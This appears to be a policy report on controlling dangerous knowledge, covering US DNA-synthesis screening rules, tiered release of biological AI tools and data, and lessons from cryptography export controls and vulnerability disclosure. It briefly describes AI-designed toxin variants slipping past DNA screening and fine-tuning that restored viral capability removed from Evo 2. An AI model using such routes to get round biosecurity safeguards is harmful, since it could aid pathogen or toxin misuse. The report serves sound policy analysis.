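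The replacement came on 5 November. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, explains how it works. Anyone who receives federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the sequence), report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening software instead of relying on each company's assurance. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

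| Rule | Whom it covers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry protocol, 2009, updated 2017 | Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium | Voluntary |
| US framework, 2024 | Recipients of federal life-science funding | Replaced in November 2026 |
| US national policy, November 2026 | The same recipients, and suppliers who want to sell to them | Phased in, with full force in October 2027 |
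| US bills S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 | S. 3741 would cover gene synthesis companies generally | Before Congress |
| UK guidance, 2024 | Suppliers and users of synthetic DNA | Voluntary when issued |
| Proposed European Biotech Act, December 2025 | Would apply across the EU | Not yet adopted |

The US policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. Suppliers that serve both covered and private customers may screen everyone for convenience, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. The policy is also an executive one, so a later president can change it without Congress.

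*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports mixed views from scientists interviewed by the journal *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would have the money to do so much so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expected the policy to make misuse harder, but criticised its vague wording and worried about pieces of DNA too short to require screening. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy applies only in the United States, and that people can alter organisms without ordering synthetic DNA.

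A law could cover the private customers. National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) describes S. 3741, introduced in January, which would direct the Commerce Department to make gene synthesis companies screen orders and customers. Policy Soup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) lists the House bill, introduced in August, as still in committee. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter supporting mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The manufacturers have a commercial reason to support a law, since it would stop competitors from saving money by skipping the checks.

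Europe is further behind. The British government's 2024 guidance asked suppliers to check sequences and customers but didn't require it. The European Commission's draft Biotech Act proposes what Mondaq's *Bridging The Gap* (2026) calls new biosecurity safeguards. EU governments agreed a position on the accompanying directive in June, but that directive concerns genetically modified micro-organisms and organ processing, according to The Brussels Times' *EU nations adopt stance on biotech law overhaul*. OTS's *EU-Ausschuss des Bundesrats* (2026) reports that a committee of Austria's upper house was still debating the Commission's proposal on 7 October.

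Foreign suppliers may adopt the American rules anyway. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that access to the US market could spread screening faster than diplomacy, because foreign companies that want federally funded customers will have to comply. This gives large exporters a strong incentive to screen, but gives none to small suppliers that sell only in their own countries.

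### How long the bottleneck may last

Screening by suppliers works only while people need a supplier, and benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, reduce that need. The US policy requires new machines to refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. In effect, the manufacturer keeps some control over what a machine makes after selling it, much as an AI developer keeps some control over what a hosted model produces. Gronvall notes that the policy doesn't cover the many machines already in laboratories. It encourages manufacturers to buy them back or exchange them but doesn't require it.

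Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) wrote *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* for Sentinel Bio, a non-profit organisation that funds DNA security and has long championed screening. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. But they accept that new ways of assembling DNA mean that screening gene-length orders is no longer enough by itself, and that AI may require changes to many current screening methods. They are working on better software and on screening shorter pieces, and they know of nobody who works full-time on securing benchtop machines. They say they are prepared to give screening lower priority if it becomes less reliable than they hoped.

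Gammack is concerned about harmful designed sequences that resemble nothing in a supplier's database. To catch one, a supplier would have to predict what it does, which is much harder than finding a match. Customer checks don't depend on recognising the sequence, so they may matter more as matching becomes less reliable. But they face the same difficulty as in the Ivins case, because a trusted customer who intends harm may have a clean record and a plausible reason for the order.

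## Can biological data and biological AI tools be released in tiers?

Screening DNA orders catches a dangerous sequence only when someone tries to buy it. Two proposals from early 2026 would act earlier, one by restricting the AI tools that could help someone design such a sequence, and the other by restricting the data developers need to train those tools.

Biological AI tools are specialised models that learn from DNA, proteins and other biological data instead of ordinary text. AlphaFold 3, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Bioinfohazards*, Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, a co-author of the data proposal, says these tools carry a different risk from chatbots. The main worry about chatbots is that they might teach novices what experts already know. A biological design tool is little use to a novice, but it may let an expert do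 things that nobody could do before.

Many of these tools are small enough for one research group to train and run. Academics usually publish them with their weights, and other researchers download and modify them. Once a university laboratory has posted a model file, it has no customer accounts to close, so it can't control access the way OpenAI and Anthropic do in their life-science programmes. It has to restrict the tool before publication, by deciding who gets which parts of it or what goes into its training data.

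Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, describe what developers give away when they release different parts of a model. The code alone may be enough for reviewers to judge a new method. With the code and training data, anyone with the skill and computing power can build an equivalent model. The code and weights together are the finished model. Some companies already release these parts separately. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a hosted version of AlphaFold 3, but only academic and other non-commercial users can download the weights.

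### NTI's framework for tools

Carter and Butchello wrote their framework for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), after six case studies, 15 expert interviews and a workshop. It sorts tools into four risk levels. To find the right one, a developer starts from a list of eight kinds of tool and the ways someone could misuse each. A tool that predicts the properties of pathogens, for instance, could help someone identify what would make one more harmful. The level depends on how far the tool could really help with such a scenario. Three features can raise it:

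- The developer trained or tested the model on new experimental data.
- The model can produce designs unlike anything in nature, especially if laboratory tests have shown that they work.
- The model works across many kinds of organism.

There is no scoring formula, so two careful developers could put the same tool at different levels. A full assessment would also consider who might want to misuse the tool and what else they would need, but Carter and Butchello accept that many developers have neither the expertise nor the money for that.

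| Risk level | NTI's example | Who may download the full model | Who may use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | A model that scores whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A general model of protein or DNA sequences, without experimental validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | A model that designs variants of one gene-therapy virus to evade existing immunity | The same, with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
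| 4, high | A model trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new data on what their variants do | The same, with a specific project that requires the tool | The same, with a reason to use the tool |

Hosting a tool lowers the requirement by one level, because the host can monitor use and keep the safeguards in place. Even a host that only counts queries can pick out an unusually heavy user and ask for more proof.

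Each level adds to the checks on users from the level before. To count as identifiable and legitimate, a user needs a working email address or phone number and a tie to a relevant institution or group. If the user also has to show a reason, the developer confirms their identity by video call or official ID and looks for signs of scientific work, such as publications or conference talks. For a specific project, the developer checks grant documents or the institution's support, or speaks to a colleague who knows the plans.

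Carter and Butchello adapted these checks from those of DNA suppliers. When a customer orders DNA that matches a pathogen, suppliers often require more than even the level 4 checks do, such as a biosafety officer's signed approval. Carter and Butchello justify the lighter checks by reasoning that software supplies no physical material. That is fair as long as somebody checks the later DNA order, but many orders are still not covered by any binding rule.

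### An enzyme tool and a virus tool

Suppose a university group trains a model on public data to predict which versions of a laundry enzyme keep working in hot water, and the model works only for this family of enzymes. The tool fits none of NTI's misuse scenarios, so it belongs at level 1. The group can post the code, data and weights under an ordinary open-source licence without vetting users.

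Suppose virologists measure how thousands of variants of a dangerous respiratory virus respond to human antibodies, then train a model on the data to predict which mutations would help the virus escape immunity. Vaccine developers would like to use the model to choose vaccines that will still work next year, but an attacker could use it to choose mutations. The new data and the choice of virus put this tool at level 4.

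A vaccine researcher at a small institute in Dhaka now wants to use the tool. For the hosted version, she has to prove who she is, show some connection to the field and explain what she wants it for. To download the weights, she also needs a documented project and has to accept a licence that forbids passing them on. The virologists have to find someone to handle such requests for as long as the tool is available.

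The virologists can notice a strange pattern of queries and close her account if she uses the hosted version, but if she downloads the weights, they depend almost entirely on the licence to prevent misuse. NTI's framework allows downloads even at level 4 because scientists need full access to check a model and build on it. Carter and Butchello also mention protected servers on which users can work with the weights but can't export them. That seems much better for a tool like this one, and the framework could reasonably have required it.

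### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

A developer can also try to make a tool safe to publish by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. Evo 2, a DNA language model released in 2025, was trained on genomes from all domains of life. Its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, but kept some that infect bacteria. They wanted to share the model openly without providing a tool for designing human viruses.

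The exclusion had the intended effect on the published model. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Evo 2 did poorly at predicting the fitness of viruses that infect humans, meaning roughly how well different variants function. Pannu, who worked on Evo 2, told The Cognitive Revolution that its performance was effectively random. The developers of ESM3, a protein model, trained versions with and without viral data, and the version without it was noticeably worse at viral tasks.

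Some of Bloomfield's co-authors, Pannu among them, then tried to restore the ability by fine-tuning Evo 2 on sequences from viruses that infect humans. The altered model became better at predicting other such sequences not used in the fine-tuning, and at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus escape immunity. They compared it with the published Evo 2, so the result shows that some of the ability returned, but not how close the model came to one trained on those viruses from the start. Predicting a sequence also falls far short of making a working virus.

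Still, leaving data out protects an open model only until someone adds it back, and these sequences are public. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) makes the same point about third parties who are less cautious than the original developers. This also complicates NTI's framework, whose level 2 example roughly describes Evo 2. A user with the right data might turn a level 2 tool into something closer to level 4 long after the developer chose its level.

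### Five levels of data

The data proposal would restrict the data that this kind of fine-tuning needs. Bloomfield and several of the same co-authors also set it out in "Biological data governance in an age of AI" (*Science*, February 2026), which sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what a model could learn from it.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Main controls |
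|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below | None, or optional monitoring |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs and limits on bulk downloads |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive in the environment or escape detection | Accredited identity and a hardware key |
| 3 | How viruses likely to infect humans spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Approval of the intended use, in a secure research environment |
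| 4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than the known natural ones | Screening in advance, in a secure environment with further identity checks |

The upper levels mostly contain functional data, which links a virus's genetic sequence to what the virus does. Few people can produce this data because the laboratory experiments take money and skill. That makes it easier to control than a model, which anyone with a copy can alter. Nobody has counted how much data would fall into each level or how many laboratories would be affected, but Pannu guesses that about 99% of biological data would stay at level 0 and that the top two levels would affect a few dozen laboratories at most.

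The rules would cover only new data. Yassif, a biosecurity specialist writing for NTI, argues that trying to remove what is already public would probably fail and could harm public health systems that rely on it. She also points out that most of the data for training future models doesn't exist yet. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a serious outbreak, because health officials then need to share it quickly. This exception is hard to argue with, but the data will still be public after the outbreak ends.

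The value of restricting functional data depends heavily on whether future models will need it. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that cells and organisms are too complicated for a model to work out from sequences alone how easily a virus spreads, though they acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences. If larger models become good at this, the sequences now online may be enough, and guarding new measurements would achieve much less. They say their framework would then need revising. In *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), the National Academies expect biological tools to keep learning from large datasets, which is a reason to consider data controls but doesn't show which data to control.

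Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in biology, AI, security, law and ethics, to write the access rules. Researchers would classify their own projects before collecting any data, and a local or regional committee would review the classification by a fixed deadline. The Board would handle the most worrying experiments, and researchers could appeal to an independent body. The deadlines and appeals are meant to avoid problems seen at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, where committees that control human genetic data can take months and scientists have found some decisions arbitrary. The rules would also bind private laboratories, unlike the new US policy on DNA orders.

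Universities or large research collaborations would control access from day to day, under government standards. They would keep sensitive data in a trusted research environment, where researchers send in code to run on the data and only checked results come out. OpenSAFELY already handles English health records this way. For the most hazardous data, the environment would also keep the weights of any model trained on it. Approved scientists would never have a copy, so the host could still withdraw access. Health researchers have shown that this works for statistical studies, but training a large AI model needs far more computing power. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to help pay for a shared platform.

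Press reports overstate the support for this plan. Axios reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework. Bloomfield and colleagues claim only that a group of that size endorsed data controls in general at a 2025 conference, and Yassif, who signed the group's statement, says it called for a wide range of measures. However, EBRC (2026), a memo from an American engineering-biology consortium, similarly proposes a shared system of managed access to biological data, with one data-use agreement to replace the current patchwork.

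### A working case

Access to one set of sensitive biological data is already restricted. The data come from *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether AI could disguise dangerous proteins from the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders. The team generated thousands of altered versions of known toxins, such as ricin, and many passed the screening. They then helped develop updates that catch more of them.

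Other scientists need the details to verify this result and improve the software further, but the same details could help someone get past the checks. Microsoft, where Wittmann works, therefore arranged with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) to release the sensitive data and tools in tiers.

One of Carter and Butchello's case studies covers an unnamed organisation, almost certainly IBBIS, that was still planning its access system. It held the design code, the disguised sequences with information on which were likely to work, and records of what the screening had caught and missed. How much applicants could see would depend on whether the organisation had confirmed their identity, whether they had some tie to the life sciences, and whether they gave a reasonable explanation for the request. They would also sign an agreement that varied with the material.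 The criteria don't require a university post, so a programmer at a DNA company could presumably qualify as easily as a professor. The organisation expected to need staff time for every applicant and to pay lawyers to work on the agreements and export rules.

There seems to be no public information on how many people have applied, how many IBBIS has turned away, or what approved applicants have done with the material. For now, the case mainly shows that scientists, a leading journal and an outside body can agree on a restricted channel, which officials couldn't do for the H5N1 papers in 2012. This channel was easier to agree on because the people who need to know how screening fails are mostly those who write or test the software. If approved applicants receive the files, though, IBBIS can't take them back.

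### Objections from open science and poorer countries

*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a post by a University of Virginia academic who sits on promotion committees, welcomes both proposals but doubts that university laboratories will follow NTI's. Promotion committees took years to accept open-source software as an achievement, and most would give little credit for a restricted release. Running a hosted service also costs money every year. NTI proposes that funders pay for hosting and for shared platforms that do the vetting, which would cover the costs but not improve researchers' chances of promotion. Most journals and many funders still require authors to make their data and tools openly available, so a young researcher who follows NTI's advice may find it harder to publish.

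Restricted data is also harder to check. Carter and Butchello reply that developers should treat peer review and attempts to reproduce a result as good reasons to grant access. This helps people who already know what they want to test, but does less for specialists who would have spotted an error while browsing open data and will never apply for access. A secure environment with many users would reduce that loss, since they could check one another's work.

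Lu and Lewis (2025), in *Governance strategies for biological AI*, criticize policy built around dual-use risk as reactive and argue that governments should also invest in the benefits they want. Reducing risk and pursuing benefits needn't conflict. Bloomfield and colleagues expect common data standards to help legitimate developers train better models, and they argue that controls on the most dangerous data would make it safer to publish models openly.

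Researchers in poorer countries have more to lose from tiered access. Several of the people Carter and Butchello interviewed warned that tests of legitimacy tend to favour well-known, well-funded institutions. The researcher in Dhaka may do excellent work and still have few publications, no grant, and an employer the reviewer has never heard of. Carter and Butchello suggest flexible criteria, free or cheap access, and human reviewers who can accept an unusual but sensible explanation. They also point out that a hosted tool helps people who couldn't afford the computers to run it themselves. Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026) quotes the *Science* authors as saying that governments should make sure such rules don't exclude less wealthy institutions or nations, which is more a goal than a method. Flexible criteria also carry a risk, because an impostor can offer a sensible explanation too.

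Some scientists may not want to apply. One of NTI's interviewees said researchers might fear funding cuts or intimidation if they had to reveal their interests, and others thought a platform run by the US government would put off foreign users. Those users would also depend on a server that another country controls, and a government order like the one behind Anthropic's June shutdown could cut off a health ministry during an outbreak.

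## What happened when governments restricted cryptography?

Cryptography, the use of codes to keep information secret, protects a bank's payments and an enemy's military orders equally well. Until the 1970s, the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects US government communications and intercepts those of other countries, held most American knowledge of it. Then university researchers began to publish their own methods. The NSA tried to review their papers before publication, and the government used arms export law to limit the encryption that American companies could sell abroad.

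### Reviewing papers before publication

In 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers warning that papers planned for one of its conferences could violate arms export law. He gave only his home address. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) notes that the NSA's director denied trying to suppress the work and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own. The conference went ahead, and professors presented some of their students' papers so that the universities would stand behind the presenters if the government prosecuted.

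In 1978 the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, to keep his own encryption device secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The order gave no reason or end date, and the office dropped it within months, after public protests. In 1980 the NSA told the National Science Foundation that two research proposals would probably lead to results too harmful to publish. They came from Ronald Rivest and Leonard Adleman, who had helped invent RSA, a widely used encryption method. The foundation funded both men anyway.

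The NSA wanted compulsory review, but its legal position was weak. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) describes a 1978 memo in which the Justice Department concluded that the government couldn't constitutionally use the export rules to stop private researchers from publishing cryptographic ideas. The memo wasn't binding, but it gave the NSA a reason to look for an agreement.

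The American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group, whose nine members included the NSA's general counsel. In 1981 the group recommended a trial of voluntary review. Authors would send a paper to the NSA and a journal at the same time. The agency would promptly return it with any requests for changes, cuts or delay, and explain them as far as it could. An author who disagreed could ask a five-person committee for its opinion. The NSA's director would choose two of its members and the president's science adviser the other three. Even then, neither the author nor the journal would have to comply. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review.

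By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers and objected to two, and it settled both cases with the authors. Pierce still considers the scheme a failure, and repeats a journalist's judgement that researchers had "all but officially ignored" it. That seems too harsh, given that the field published fewer than 100 papers a year. Some of the cooperation may have required little extra effort from researchers, since MIT already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment.

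The scheme faded but never formally ended. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) reports that it was still in effect 15 years later, that the NSA had asked for only a few changes, and that research had apparently suffered no lasting harm. Wallerstein thought it suited cryptography because the field had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another, and because the NSA was competent to judge their papers. Both advantages depended on the field staying small and mostly American, but it grew and spread to other countries. The NSA worried that the scheme might fail to stop a breakthrough paper. Since authors sent their papers to journals and the agency at the same time, other people would already have copies by the time the agency objected.

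The NSA could keep its own discoveries secret for much longer. In the 1970s it suggested changes to the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher for government and commercial use, and critics suspected sabotage. According to the National Research Council, some of the changes appear to have strengthened DES against differential cryptanalysis, an attack then little known. IBM, which designed the cipher, knew of the attack by 1974 and kept quiet at the NSA's request. Very few people were looking for it, so it stayed secret for about 15 years, until two Israeli researchers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published it around 1990.

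### Encryption as a munition

American law classed most encryption software as a munition, so exporting it required a licence from the State Department. In 1992 the government agreed to approve mass-market software quickly if it used certain ciphers with keys of no more than 40 bits. A key is the secret number that locks and unlocks a message, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys.

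A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. A computer that tries a million keys per second takes just under 13 days to try them all, and on average it finds the right one in half that time. The last column of the table uses the speed of a machine that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built in 1998 for less than $250,000.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try all at 1 million per second | Time to try all at 90 billion per second |
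|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 13 days | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 2,300 years | 9 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 10²⁵ years | 10²⁰ years |

In January 1997, Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, used about 250 idle workstations to break a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. The government allowed general export of 56-bit products at the end of 1998, after the machine in the table had broken a 56-bit key in 56 hours.

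### PGP and the printed book

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), which gave ordinary computer users encryption far stronger than the export limit allowed. He gave it away, other people posted it online, and it soon spread abroad. Federal investigators spent about three years considering whether Zimmermann had illegally exported a munition, though prosecuting him wouldn't have recovered any of the copies. They dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him.

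The rules also treated the same code differently on paper and on disk. In 1994 the State Department told Phil Karn, an engineer, that he could export a cryptography textbook with source code printed in it, but then refused to let him export a floppy disk containing that code. In 1995 MIT Press published the source code of PGP as a book. Two years later, Zimmermann's company printed a new version in 12 volumes, totalling more than 6,000 pages. The books left the country legally, and volunteers in Europe scanned them and corrected the scanned text to produce a working program. That took more than 1,000 hours, but only one group had to do it because everyone else could download the result.

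This workaround is similar to that of the Arab merchant in Darfur, who got labour for his millet by holding a beer party. The government could hardly block this workaround without restricting books, which American courts protect very strongly.

### What the courts decided

Two lawsuits tested whether the government could require a licence for publishing encryption code. Their legal effect is narrower than the principle people often cite them for, that code is speech.

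Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. After the State Department told him he needed a licence, he sued in 1995 and won in the district court. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed by two to one that the rules were an unconstitutional restraint on speech. But that September the court decided to rehear the case before more judges and withdrew the panel's opinion, so the ruling isn't a binding precedent. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, and the case went back to the district court, which dismissed it in 2003 after the government said it wouldn't enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein.

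Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on a website for his course on computers and the law. Officials told him he could export a printed chapter containing the code, but would need a licence to post it online. He lost in the district court. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. That ruling still stands, but the court did not decide whether the export rules violated the amendment, and sent the case back for reconsideration under new export rules.

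Neither case produced a lasting appeals court ruling that encryption export controls were unconstitutional. They left open what protection other files have, such as AI model weights, which the US government has also tried to put under export controls.

The US government moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's looser controls at the end of 1996. In January 2000 it allowed companies to export retail encryption products with keys of any length to most countries after a single technical review. People could post publicly available source code online if they notified the government. Some controls remain, including those on sales to countries under embargo.

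### FREAK and Logjam

Many servers still offered "export-grade" encryption in 2015, after the rules that led to it had ended. Companies had built these weaker modes into the programs that secure web connections so that they could sell the programs abroad. The 40-bit limit applied to the key that encrypts the traffic. According to *FREAK Attack* (Woodfield, 2015), the rules also limited the RSA keys in exported web software to 512 bits. RSA keys have to be longer because an attacker can break one by factoring a large number, which is much quicker than trying every key.

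FREAK, an attack that researchers announced in March 2015, worked on connections between such a server and a browser with a particular bug. An attacker who could intercept the connection changed the browser's request for strong encryption to one for export-grade encryption. The server replied with a 512-bit key, which the buggy browser accepted even though it had not requested one. Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) reports that researchers broke the export-grade key of the NSA's own website for about $100. Servers usually kept the same key until someone restarted them, so an attacker could pay once and then read many visitors' traffic.

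University of Michigan researchers found that 36% of 14 million HTTPS (encrypted) websites with browser-trusted certificates accepted export-grade RSA, according to Softpedia's *Strong SSL TLS Ciphers Downgraded to Use Weak Crypto Key*. The share of connections at risk was smaller, because the attack also required a vulnerable browser and someone able to intercept the traffic.

The Logjam attack, published in May 2015, used a flaw in the connection protocol itself to force connections into another export-grade mode, this one for Diffie-Hellman, a method by which two computers agree on a key. Among the million most popular websites, 8.4% of those using HTTPS were vulnerable. Breaking the 512-bit version took a week of preparation for each set of public numbers servers used. But 82% of the vulnerable servers shared one set, so after that week an attacker could break any connection to them in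 about a minute.

Browser makers fixed both problems by refusing the short keys, 15 years after the US government relaxed its export rules. The problems also affected Americans, although the rules had never stopped them from using strong encryption at home.

### Did the controls fail?

The export controls appear to have failed. Foreign users could get PGP within months of its release, a student could break the encryption that companies were allowed to export, and the government eventually dropped most of the rules. The people the NSA most wanted to stop, such as foreign governments and organised criminals, also had the strongest reasons to find better encryption than the default.

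Most people never look for encryption software and use whatever comes with their browser or phone. The companies that make these products have offices, contracts and foreign sales, so a government can put pressure on them. Netscape, whose browser dominated the early web, made a strong version for Americans and a weaker 40-bit version for everyone else. Some Americans used the weak one too, because downloading the strong one involved proving where they lived. The controls therefore kept strong encryption out of many ordinary products for most of the 1990s, even though anyone determined enough could get it.

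It is harder to say how much of the delay came from the controls, because encryption also slowed down the computers of the time, website certificates cost money, and a US patent on RSA lasted until September 2000. Use also stayed low long after the rules changed. At the start of 2016, only about 40% of the pages Firefox loaded used HTTPS. The controls probably delayed better protection for ordinary users by several years, but other obstacles would have delayed mass use anyway. The public can't weigh that harm against the benefit of the controls, because the NSA doesn't publish what it learned from badly encrypted messages.

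### EternalBlue: a secret tool escapes

The NSA also kept secret methods of attack, including EternalBlue, an exploit that let an intruder take control of a Windows computer over a network. The agency had reportedly used it for more than five years. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained it, along with other NSA tools. The agency then reportedly warned Microsoft about the flaw, and the rest happened within two months:

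- On 14 March 2017, Microsoft released a patch for supported versions of Windows.
- On 14 April, the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue.
- On 12 May, someone released WannaCry, a program that used EternalBlue to spread from computer to computer, encrypted the files on each one and demanded a ransom.

WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted at least 81 of the National Health Service's 236 trusts, which run hospitals and other services. The United States and Britain later blamed North Korea. Another destructive program, NotPetya, used the same exploit in June.

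The NSA could not recall the exploit, but an exploit works only while its target has the flaw. Anyone who had installed the March patch was safe from EternalBlue, and most of the infected computers ran Windows 7, for which the patch was free. There is no similar patch against a leaked AI model or a published method for making a pathogen, because neither depends on a single flaw that someone can repair.

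The case can also be used to argue either for or against secrecy. The NSA kept EternalBlue secret for years, which gave it a useful intelligence tool and may have prevented earlier attacks by others. But the flaw stayed unpatched during those years, and the public then had only 59 days to install the patch before WannaCry. If the NSA had warned Microsoft earlier, hospitals would have had more time.

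### Coordinated disclosure

Security researchers who find a flaw usually try to give defenders that time. In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the software's maker privately, the maker prepares a patch, and the finder publishes the details after the patch is available or a deadline passes. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days. If a patch arrives in that period, the team waits another 30 days so users can install it.

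Reporting a flaw privately to the maker, then publishing it after a deadline, is a compromise between keeping it secret and publishing it at once. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) describes the arguments on each side. Publishing immediately gives attackers instructions, but it also lets users protect themselves and puts pressure on the maker to fix the flaw. The deadline keeps some of that pressure, because the maker knows when the flaw will become public even if it ignores the report.

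Unlike the export controls, coordinated disclosure is designed to keep information secret only until enough people have installed the patch. Everyone who knows the secret has a reason to keep it until then, but secrecy is harder to maintain when the repair takes a long time or involves many people. In June 2017, Google researchers told chip makers about serious flaws in their processors, later named Meltdown and Spectre. The companies planned to announce the flaws on 9 January 2018, but published six days early after outsiders noticed unusual changes to Linux, which its developers write in public, and began to work out the reason.

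### Google's secret quantum circuits

In March 2026, Google limited what it disclosed about an attack on elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin, Ethereum and much of the internet. A user publishes a public key calculated from a private one, and no ordinary computer can feasibly reverse the calculation. A large enough quantum computer could reverse it with Shor's algorithm, which dates from 1994, but no such machine exists yet.

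Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, reported a way to run the attack with far fewer resources. It would need at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, or 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. A logical qubit is a quantum computer's error-corrected unit of memory, and a Toffoli gate is a resource-intensive operation that largely determines the running time. They estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, about a twentieth of the previous estimate, could find a private key about nine minutes after receiving the public key.

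They published these figures so that people would switch sooner to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. But they withheld the circuits, which are the step-by-step instructions for the calculation, and gave a zero-knowledge proof that the circuits existed. Such a proof shows that a statement is true without revealing why. In a simple example from Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), someone proves that a program added two secret numbers and got 5. Anyone can check the proof without learning whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

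Google's secret input was a circuit for adding two points on an elliptic curve, the most expensive part of the attack. Ordinary computers can test this part because it consists of reversible arithmetic. The proof worked as follows:

1. Google published a fingerprint of the circuit, a short code that would change if anyone altered the circuit.
2. A public program used the secret circuit to generate 9,024 random-looking test inputs. Google therefore couldn't choose easy tests for a circuit it had already designed.
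3. The program ran the circuit on every input, checked the answers, and counted the qubits and gates.
4. Proof software turned the record of this run into a short mathematical proof that the program had finished without an error and that the costs were within the stated limits.

A circuit that failed on 1% of inputs would have less than a one in 10³⁹ chance of passing all the tests. If it failed on only 0.1%, the chance would be about one in 8,000, and a cheat could make trivial changes to the circuit until one version passed. But the cheat would gain little, because Shor's algorithm tolerates rare errors in this step.

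On 17 April Trail of Bits, a security company, announced that it had used bugs in the program behind the proof to forge one for a circuit that seemed to need no Toffoli gates. The circuit really used about six million, but one bug let malformed instructions run without being counted. Another let the circuit erase information, which quantum circuits can't do in this way. Google fixed the program, and its scientific claims were unaffected. A reader who accepts such a proof doesn't have to trust Google's word about the circuit, but still has to trust the code that checks it.

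The secret lasted about two months. On 1 June, Craig Gidney, the Google researcher who had found the improvement, wrote in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026) that André Schrottenloher, a researcher in Rennes, had matched the circuits. Schrottenloher had combined ideas from the Google team's earlier papers, and he published the full design and code in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026).

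A public contest went further. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 100 people, working with AI agents, posted improvements for others to build on. The table gives an approximate comparison of circuits for a single point addition, since the projects define the task and count resources slightly differently.

| Circuit | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
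| Google, fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Google, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million |
| Contest, version suited to Shor's algorithm | 1,162 | 1.7 million |

The resources needed for the whole attack fell too. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (November 2026) cites a set of designs that need only about 25 to 28 million Toffoli gates, compared with Google's 70 to 90 million. The smallest of these designs uses 1,380 logical qubits and the largest 2,022.

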